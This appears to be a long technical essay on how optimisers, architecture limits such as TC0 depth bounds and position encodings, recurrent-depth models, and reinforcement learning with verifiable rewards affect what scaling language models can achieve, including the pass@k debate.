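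For language models, the practical choice of optimiser is between AdamW, the long-standing default, which scales the step for each weight separately, and Muon, which adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole. Muon's speed advantage seems modest for larger models. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten optimisers and found that the fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

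The optimizers AdamW and Muon produce different weights. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), a measure of how many directions the weight matrices use was 66 after pretraining with AdamW and 115 with Muon. But models with different weights may still have the same abilities.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested whether the difference matters later. They pretrained models of 1.2 billion parameters with AdamW, with Muon and with mixtures of the two, and then fine-tuned each model on instructions with every mixture. Models forgot less of their pretraining text when the optimiser stayed the same, so the first optimiser had a lasting effect. On six benchmarks, though, matching the optimisers brought almost no benefit, and the scores depended on how good each optimiser was in its own stage.

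That conclusion rests mainly on models trained on 24 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues also trained some on 193 billion, and there the average scores look different:

| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 |

Fine-tuning with Muon rather than AdamW improved the Muon-pretrained model by almost three points but did not improve the AdamW-pretrained model. This could mean that the two kinds of solution become more different with longer training, but it is a single comparison. Switching to Muon did not worsen the results of existing models of up to 14 billion parameters pretrained with AdamW.

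So the optimiser affects which solution a model learns as well as how fast it learns, but nobody has shown that changing the optimiser makes language models learn general rules instead of heuristics. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) comes closest. It uses a toy task that involves moving round a cycle by different numbers of places. Models trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW failed to learn what the different moves have in common. Plain stochastic gradient descent did better with one loss function but failed with the one that language models use.

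### Branwen's catapult proposal

Branwen combines most of these ideas in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. If ordinary training stops at the nearest set of shortcuts, the remedy would be a network large enough to have smooth paths out of that region, trained with steps large enough to move it along them. The essay proposes training a dense network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words, chosen for variety and stripped of repetition. The learning rate would rise and fall in cycles, with high phases for exploring and low phases for consolidating.

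Branwen suggests that this explains why people learn from so little text, remember so little of it and yet generalise so well. Such a network would look bad for most of its training, which could be why nobody has found it by chance. The essay also cites recent work that favours larger models, strong regularisation and many passes over the data when text is limited.

This training would take less computation than it might seem. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass of a 100-trillion-parameter network over 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of what training GPT-3 took. A thousand passes would take about 200 times as much as GPT-3.

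Branwen's rating of "unlikely" seems right to me. The essay describes a grokking network as wandering or being thrown out of a narrow minimum, but Nanda's network built the general circuit gradually while the memorised one was still in place. It also trained on all its data at every step, so there was no random noise to move it.

Varma's account also implies that a small dataset works against general rules, because it is easy to memorise. Below the break-even size, a network will even lose a rule it has already found. Branwen hopes that very varied text, with little in it worth memorising, would avoid this problem.

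The third reason is the size of the gap to close. With 100 million tokens, both versions of the Chinchilla formula predict a loss above 4 nats for a network of any size, about twice Chinchilla's loss. Branwen replies that these formulas don't apply to such a different way of training. That may be true, since they describe a single pass over the data, but then the proposal needs a new scaling law, because the old ones can't be used to support it.

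The essay suggests an inexpensive test. Researchers would train small models of several sizes with both the ordinary recipe and the new one, then measure their error on the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, where collections of heuristics fail. The new recipe may do worse at first, but if its error falls more steeply as models grow, it must eventually do better. Researchers could then look inside the better models for a real algorithm, as Nanda and Zhong did. A second test would check whether small image networks trained with the new recipe resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

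To isolate the effect of size, the test would also need large networks trained with ordinary steps and small ones trained with large steps. If only the step size mattered, the improvement would be due to a better training recipe rather than size. I know of no published test of this kind, and the blogger Goedecke wrote in 2026 that the proposal had received little public attention.

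## How architecture limits and directs what scale can reach

Branwen's proposal changes a network's size and training but keeps its architecture. The choice of architecture affects what a network can compute, which of those computations training finds easily, and how fast the loss falls as the network grows. An architecture can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own evidence.

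### A fixed number of steps for each token

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input at once, one layer after another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it does 96 steps in sequence before choosing its next token, whether the question has ten words or a thousand. A longer question only adds work within each step.

Many problems need very few rounds if each round can count. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and reports whether at least (or at most) k of them are ones. To find the parity of four bits, let one round of gates test these four statements about the number of ones:

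- it is at least 1
- it is less than 2
- it is at least 3
- it is less than 4

Three of the statements are true if the number of ones is odd, and two are true if it is even. One more gate gives the answer by testing whether at least three are true. A string of 1,000 bits needs 1,000 gates in the first round, but still only two rounds. A lack of depth therefore does not explain the failure to learn long parities.

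TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer that answers immediately, provided the length of its internal numbers in bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of input tokens. Such a transformer therefore can't solve any problem outside TC0. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so more precise arithmetic doesn't remove this limit.

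### Five cups and a ball

Problems in which the order of events matters are harder to do in a fixed number of rounds. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups two at a time:

| Swap | Start | 2 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the ball | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Counting the swaps of each kind doesn't help. If the ball is at position 1, swapping 1 with 2 and then 2 with 3 takes it to position 3, but the same two swaps in the opposite order take it to position 2.

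Following the ball through a sequence of any length is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, which allows the number of rounds to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If so, no transformer can solve the five-cup problem for every length without writing down intermediate steps. This result needs at least five cups, because the problem with four is in TC0.

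The limit matters less than it might seem, because the number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of swaps. Any two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the cups, and there are only 120 rearrangements of five cups. A network can combine 1,024 swaps in pairs to get 512 rearrangements, combine those in pairs to get 256, and reach the overall result after ten rounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. A network with dozens of layers can handle sequences far longer than any it will be given, if training finds this method.

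Other problems seem to need many more rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include planning and drawing conclusions from a list of if-then rules, where each rule may have several conditions and become usable only after others have fired. Nobody knows a general way to shorten long chains of such rules. Transformers can't solve this rule problem exactly for inputs of every length unless TC0 contains everything a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is even less likely than TC0 containing NC1.

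These results hold only for sufficiently long inputs and for networks that don't grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short. Still, widening every layer of a given network increases the work done in each round, but not the number of rounds.

The results don't explain the experimental failures on ring graphs either. Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected is probably also outside TC0. But the smallest transformer tested by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues failed on rings of only seven points, and a theorem about ever longer inputs can't explain a failure on inputs that short.

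Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. Parallel processing makes training on trillions of tokens practical, so the property that allows transformers to scale may also keep their computations shallow. They add that the restriction might help learning by ruling out unhelpful solutions, though they have no evidence for this.

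### How written reasoning adds steps

The theorem assumes that the model doesn't read its own earlier output. A language model that writes out its reasoning does read it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. The information goes through all the layers, comes out as a token and goes through all the layers again. If a 96-layer model writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, the longest chain of dependent steps passes through about 96,000 layers instead of 96.

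On the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. A shallow network can work out each new position, because it depends only on the previous position and the next swap. The same method can imitate an ordinary computer program. At each step, the model writes down what has changed and uses attention to look up the latest value of whatever the next step needs. The number of steps can therefore grow with the difficulty of the problem while the network stays the same size.

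It also avoids the parallelism tradeoff during pretraining. When the training text already contains the worked steps, the model can learn to predict all of them in parallel. It has to write them one after another only when it is in use.

However, written steps have to be reliable. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and cannot detect its mistakes completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The model also has to select the right steps to write, and the multiplication experiments showed that this is a separate problem.

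The limit on serial steps therefore restricts what scaling can achieve in models that answer immediately. It is a weak objection to AI systems built from transformers, because changing how the network is used removes the limit, even though adding parameters or data does not.

### Limits that rest on unproved assumptions

The claim that transformers can't solve the cup problem depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which nobody has proved. The theorem that places transformers inside TC0 doesn't depend on that assumption. Other supposed limits of transformers depended on different assumptions, and in October 2026 one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

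Standard attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A thousand tokens make a million pairs, and 100,000 tokens make ten billion. Researchers had argued that no method could do much better, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH is about logic puzzles with n variables, each true or false, and a set of clauses. Each clause is a short list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. SETH is roughly the conjecture that, as the clauses get longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2^n combinations. It was already known that, if SETH is true, the simpler problem of finding two perpendicular vectors among n vectors takes close to n² time in the worst case. The argument about attention used the same kind of reasoning.

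OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm and a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. The argument that attention needs quadratic time relied on the hypothesis, so it no longer holds. Attention may still need quadratic time, because a conclusion can be true even if an assumption used to reach it is false. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) stresses this point about the many results that relied on the hypothesis.

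The refutation doesn't make attention any faster to compute in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated when the new algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the fastest version, this happens only when the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Whether someone will find a fast and exact way to compute attention is again an open question.

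The assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1 is separate from SETH, so the refutation did not affect it. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP is related but does not settle it. The proof shows that circuits that can only add and multiply must become enormous to compute the permanent, a quantity defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. The permanent is on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems beyond transformers. However, *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than these, and that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

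### Rules that fail on longer inputs

A transformer may be able to express a rule for inputs of every length and still learn one that works only for the lengths it was trained on. Addition, for example, lies well inside TC0, yet models trained on short numbers often fail on longer ones. One cause is the way transformers represent token order.

Attention by itself treats its input as an unordered collection. To distinguish 12 from 21, the network needs a position encoding, which is extra information about each token's position. The simplest kind gives every position its own list of adjustable numbers. If no training example has more than 20 tokens, the numbers for position 21 never receive a gradient and keep their random starting values. Using a network ten times larger, or a thousand times more examples with at most 20 tokens, would not change this. Skalse's fully connected network failed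 to copy even numbers for a similar reason.

Another kind of encoding records only the distance between two tokens, so "look at the previous token" means the same thing anywhere in a text. That suits many tasks but not addition in the usual notation. If each digit and the plus sign count as one token, the two units digits are four places apart in 123 + 456 but six places apart in 12345 + 67890. An attention head that has learned to look four places back will fetch the wrong digit in the longer sum.

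A third option is to label each digit by its place value. The units digits of both numbers then share a label, as do the tens digits, so the rule "find the digit with the same label" is correct for numbers of any length. The labels also need training. One way to do this is to start the numbering at a random point in each example, so that high labels appear even in short sums.

The network can be the same size in all three cases, and the examples can contain the same sums, but the rule that is easiest to learn changes. Zichao Wei's tiny multiplication network is an extreme case of this effect, because its grid made the general rule local.

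Besides position encoding, the random starting weights also determined whether some addition networks generalised to longer numbers. The path-tracing transformer managed longer paths after a change in how much of its earlier work it could access, so changing the set-up can remove a failure that looks like a limit of the architecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training a transformer on a problem that may lie outside the complexity class TC0. If the transformer generalises perfectly to harder cases than it was trained on, that is a hint that the problem lies inside TC0. Failure to generalise doesn't show that the problem lies outside, because transformers often fail to generalise on problems known to lie inside, such as addition and parity.

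Longer training examples help too, and frontier models learn from very long texts. For many purposes, a rule that works up to the length of the longest training example is good enough. But general intelligence, as defined here, also requires handling kinds of problems absent from training, and problems with longer chains of dependent steps are among the simplest of these to test.

### Architectures whose loss falls at different rates

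Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially the LSTM. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary of everything it has read. Because it takes a new serial step for every token, even a small one can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through any number of swaps, which a transformer probably can't do. But it has to fit the whole text into its summary, and it can't process the tokens of a training text in parallel.

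The transformer nevertheless makes better use of computation, and its lead grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5. At the amounts of computation typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gap was about 77-fold. Earlier estimates of the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold.

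A gap of this kind grows when two architectures have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the excess loss of architecture A falls as C^−0.10 and that of architecture B as C^−0.08, where C is the computation in some unit and the two are equal at C = 1. To match A, B then needs the following:

| Computation used by A | Computation B needs for the same loss | Ratio |
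|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^3.75 | 5.6 |
| 10^6 | 10^7.5 | 32 |
| 10^9 | 10^11.25 | 178 |

If the exponents were equal and B were five times less efficient, the ratio would be five in every row. Gundlach and colleagues found a constant ratio like this for other improvements. The efficiency gap between a modern transformer and an early one seemed to stay the same at every scale, as did the gap between two standard optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent.

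Adjustments within one family of architectures mostly shift the scaling curve, whereas changing the family can alter its slope. This fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that the exact shape of a transformer hardly matters. It also qualifies Ord's account, in which better algorithms improve only the constant factor.

The measured slopes are uncertain because they depend on the assumed floor, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9, and because the tuning of small networks can easily distort a slope, as Porian's work showed. The fits begin at 10^16 operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about frontier models.

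Because the slopes differ, researchers who compare small networks can pick the wrong architecture. In the invented example, if B starts with a 20-fold advantage in efficiency, it beats A at 10^3 units of computation but loses to it at 10^6. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten real architectures, including standard transformers, networks based on convolution and the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. It found that the best architecture at one size was not always the best at another.

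This complicates both the scaling hypothesis and the criticism of it. Someone who had kept scaling up LSTMs since 2017 would have fallen further and further behind, so the success of scaling depended on choosing the right architecture. But critics can't use results from small networks to dismiss an architecture, or to promise that a new design will keep winning at larger scale.

### Small networks that run many times

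A transformer can take more serial steps without written reasoning by running the same layers several times before it answers. Such recurrent-depth models can add steps without adding parameters. In 2025, two very small networks of this kind did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

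The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had 27 million parameters and solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), it did better than many commercial language models at the time. The model used two networks, one for high-level and one for low-level processing. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model did better with a single network of only 7 million parameters, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, gives its scores as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

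The model keeps three things in memory: the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of working values z. It improves its answer as follows:

1. Update z from x, y and the old z, and repeat this n times.
2. Update y from z and the old y.
3. Go back to the first step, up to 16 times in all.

If n is 6, for example, the network runs up to 112 times. Each pass can correct mistakes left by the one before. With so few parameters, the network also has little capacity to memorise its training puzzles. The extra passes don't take it outside TC0, because their number would have to grow with the length of the input, and it has a fixed upper limit.

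The designers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model emphasised its two levels, but *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses traced most of the gain to recurrence. In one of these, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025), the ARC Prize organisers found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well in place of the two levels, and that the loop of repeated refinement contributed much more than the two-level design. They also found that most of the performance came from training on the example pairs of the puzzles used in the evaluation.

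The comparison with large language models is therefore uneven. The small networks could solve only one kind of puzzle, while the language models had to solve the same puzzles with general abilities. The small networks show that repeated computation can replace a great deal of size on a narrow task. The drop from 45% to 8% between the two versions of the test suggests that what the small networks learned didn't carry over well to harder puzzles. Frontier language models have since scored far higher on both versions, helped by long written reasoning as well as size.

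### The argument from brain structure

A broader objection is that one architecture can't turn into every other architecture by growing. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues this from brain anatomy. Regions of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, differ in the structure of their circuits and not just in size. The region that first processes images has a dense fourth layer, which suits spatial detail. A region that detects motion has thick fifth and sixth layers, which suit tracking change over time and making long-distance connections. Individual neurons also differ in shape, in how they fire and in which genes they use, and these differences are correlated.

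A large transformer, by contrast, repeats the same block many times and uses it for text, images and sound. It processes a picture by cutting it into patches and treating them like words. Seol calls the subnetworks of mixture-of-experts models clones because they share the same design, though their weights differ. Seol thinks the transformer resembles the hippocampus, the part of the brain that links and recalls sequences of events, and that engineers have mistaken the transformer for a whole cortex. Seol proposes building separate modules for vision, hearing, memory and control, each with its own structure.

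The best evidence for this view comes from image recognition. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the image. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 4.3 billion weights for an image of only 32 × 32 pixels. The convolutional network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Image transformers, which came later, needed much more training data than convolutional networks to become competitive.

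But with enough data they became competitive, and sometimes better. Seol describes this as scale making up for missing structure. A defender of scaling can accept that description, because this is what scale is supposed to do, and Sutton's bitter lesson is that it has happened repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found the same pattern when comparing networks with brains. Convolutional networks resembled recordings from the visual system quite well even before training. Architectures with less built-in structure needed more data to catch up, but the differences between architectures shrank on larger datasets.

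Seol's own opening example shows another weakness in the anatomical evidence. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors, whose connections were all known. They found transistors that seemed to serve a single video game, but they didn't learn how the chip worked. If even a complete wiring diagram doesn't reveal the computation, variation in the layers of the cortex can't show which differences intelligence requires and which reflect evolution, energy use or the way brains grow. Seol concedes that structure alone doesn't determine what a circuit computes, and that the regions of the cortex are variations on common motifs.

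A network can compute what another architecture computes without changing its own architecture. A transformer can imitate a 3 × 3 convolution if nine attention heads each learn to attend to a different position in the 3 × 3 neighbourhood. But it needs more data to do this, because it has to learn a pattern that is built into the convolutional network. This matters more when data are scarce, as human-written text increasingly is.

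The objection is strongest for serial depth. Widening a network doesn't give it more sequential steps than it has layers, so in this respect growth can't turn a transformer into a recurrent network. Engineers have got round this limit by having the network write out its reasoning and by repeating layers, both of which change how the network runs.

The record of general architectures overtaking specialised ones is also weaker evidence for the scaling hypothesis than it seems. The transformer overtook the LSTM because researchers designed a new architecture, and a larger LSTM would not have caught up. Hardware influenced the choice too. Seol draws on Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which researchers favour whatever runs well on the available chips, and graphics processors are very good at the large matrix multiplications that transformers use. Researchers have rarely run large-scale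 tests of designs that suit these chips badly. These designs' results in small networks don't show whether any of them would scale better than the transformer, because the ranking of architectures can change with size.

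## Finding non-obvious solutions by reinforcement learning and search

A network can have a suitable architecture for a solution and still never learn it, because nothing in its training leads there. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text as people would, so the model gives little probability to steps that people hardly ever take. Training towards a goal favours changes that look like progress, but some solutions require steps that look like setbacks. On the parity task, the gradient contains almost no information about the answer, while a deceptive objective gives a clear signal that leads training away from the solution.

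### A maze with dead ends near the goal

A woven finger trap is a simple case of deception. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, so you have to push them together to get free. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built a maze with the same property for a simulated robot.

A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley trained it by evolution instead of gradient descent. Their algorithm kept a population of 250 networks, tested them in the maze and copied the highest-scoring ones with random changes, which could add units and connections.

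In the ordinary version, the closer a robot finished to the goal, the higher its network scored. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, while the correct route passes through places much farther from it. A robot stuck in a dead end could therefore outscore one partway along the correct route.

Novelty search used the same algorithm but scored each robot by how far it finished from the nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. The hundredth robot to enter the same dead end scored almost nothing. A robot that stopped in an unexplored corridor scored well even if it was far from the goal, and later networks could build on what it had learned.

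| What the score rewarded | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| A new finishing point | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than picking networks at random. In the medium maze it always succeeded, but it needed about three times as many tests as novelty search (an average of 56,334 against 18,274) and produced networks with almost three times as many connections.

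Novelty search depends on someone choosing which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering through the empty space outside. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100. Novelty search also succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which can treat robots on opposite sides of the maze as the same. Text resembles the opened maze, since there are always more new strings to produce and nearly all of them are useless.

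A larger network would not remove this kind of trap. Spare units opened up directions in which the loss fell in the teacher and student experiments, but in the maze the score itself is misleading. Extra units don't change how it ranks a dead end against the first half of the right route.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, so in principle it can find solutions that nobody has written down. With verifiable rewards, it works like this:

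1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Have the model write a group of attempts, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Work out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group's average.
5. Adjust the weights to make the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

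A popular version called GRPO, which *CALM* (2025) describes as one of the methods behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, calculates an "advantage" for each attempt in step 4:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problem then contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on rewards.

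This is how reinforcement learning gets stuck. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

1 − 0.9999^16 ≈ 0.16%

Only about one group in 625, or one per 10,000 attempts, would teach the model anything about that problem. At a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups would. Many problems can be so hard for a model that they rarely give it any useful signal. *GHPO* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters failed 52% of about 900,000 competition problems, and predicts that over half of such a dataset would give no useful signal.

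Partial credit can help, as intermediate supervision did for multiplication. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a specific film quotation. When only the exact words earned a reward, models that never produced the quotation by chance never learned it, but a reward for getting closer could teach a model behaviour it almost never showed at the start.

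But partial credit can also mislead, as closeness to the goal does in the maze. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), methods that used denser rewards, encouraged variety or assigned credit more precisely all failed on a graph search task when the starting model never found a correct answer. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set solved the problem without changing the algorithm, because they gave the model intermediate steps to learn from that its reward had not provided.

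### Why the starting model matters

A better pretrained base model can make reinforcement learning work on a problem where success was previously too rare to provide a useful reward. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all ten about once in 10,000 attempts, since 0.4^10 is about 0.0001. If a larger model gets each step right 63% of the time, it succeeds in about 1% of attempts, almost a hundred times as often.

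*The Coverage Principle* (Fan Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies coverage, the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers. It shows in theory that coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training, or picking the best of many samples, to succeed. It also finds that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, even though the pretraining loss can be a poor guide to later performance.

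Coverage depends on more than size. In Clay's experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model that initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time showed no visible progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with a starting rate of 0.5% failed, but so did an 8-billion-parameter model from another series, because it never produced the quotation at all. The 1.7-billion-parameter model may have needed more steps, since at its starting rate only about 8% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

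Pretraining data can give a model the initial chance of success that reinforcement learning needs. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems and controlled exactly what each model saw. When the pretraining data included no problems set in a certain context, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to that context. When it included 1%, reinforcement learning could do so even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that context had only two.

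### The pass@k dispute

If reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to start from, it may do no more than make existing successes frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success rate p, the chance is

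pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve B at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On a competition test, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

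With so many attempts, a model could get a numerical answer right by luck, so Yue's team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The programming results point the same way, and luck is unlikely to explain them because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. The team also found that base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, but checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current training makes models sample existing reasoning more efficiently but does not create new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did improve results at every k.

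### Evidence that training can go beyond the base model

A model whose pass@256 falls during training may still have learned to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

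Their explanation starts from the usual group of eight attempts at a problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing all 256 attempts is about 10^−15. More training on such a problem can't raise pass@256, but it reinforces the solution the model already uses most, at the expense of others. Most updates in ordinary training are of this kind. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

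Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from those problems. Chen's team gave each failure a reward of −1, which makes a model less likely to repeat its wrong answers even when it has produced no right one. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a method based on this idea raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is three problems.

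*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger counterexample. Its puzzles require a small machine to accept or reject strings of coloured marks. They use a programming language invented for the study, so solutions could not have appeared in any model's pretraining text. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with ordinary GRPO made no progress.

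Rewarding the model for the share of tests its program passed worked at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Sun and colleagues then continued training this model but rewarded only complete solutions. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps but, as with parity, the flat curve didn't mean that training had failed. The rate then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving all the test puzzles.

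In further tests with simulated bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder cases and some new combinations of skills, but had trouble when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. Training had given them abilities the base model lacked, but not a general ability to invent methods.

Cai and colleagues also got past the base model's limit, by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The result is useful for training models but is weaker evidence about discovery, because the teacher supplied the first successes.

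These results conflict less than the conclusions people have drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues pretrained small models on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gain reached 42 points when the difficulty was well chosen. Yue's benchmarks cover familiar kinds of mathematics and code, so they resemble the problems on which Zhang's team also found only sharpening.

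*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between a base model having the individual skills a solution needs and having some chance of producing the whole solution. If a model has both, training only needs to make the solution more likely. A model that has the skills but never produces a complete solution must learn to combine them, and a model without the skills must acquire them first. In experiments with three small models, some versions that performed every skill reliably still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a full solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples that combined the skills was enough for these versions to start learning.

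The theoretical argument that models can gain new abilities also relies on combining existing ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the small steps a model can already do until it can combine them into complex solutions it couldn't produce before. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way.

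Some researchers have looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clear by the end. The paper presents this as direct evidence that training builds new behaviour. The finding is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

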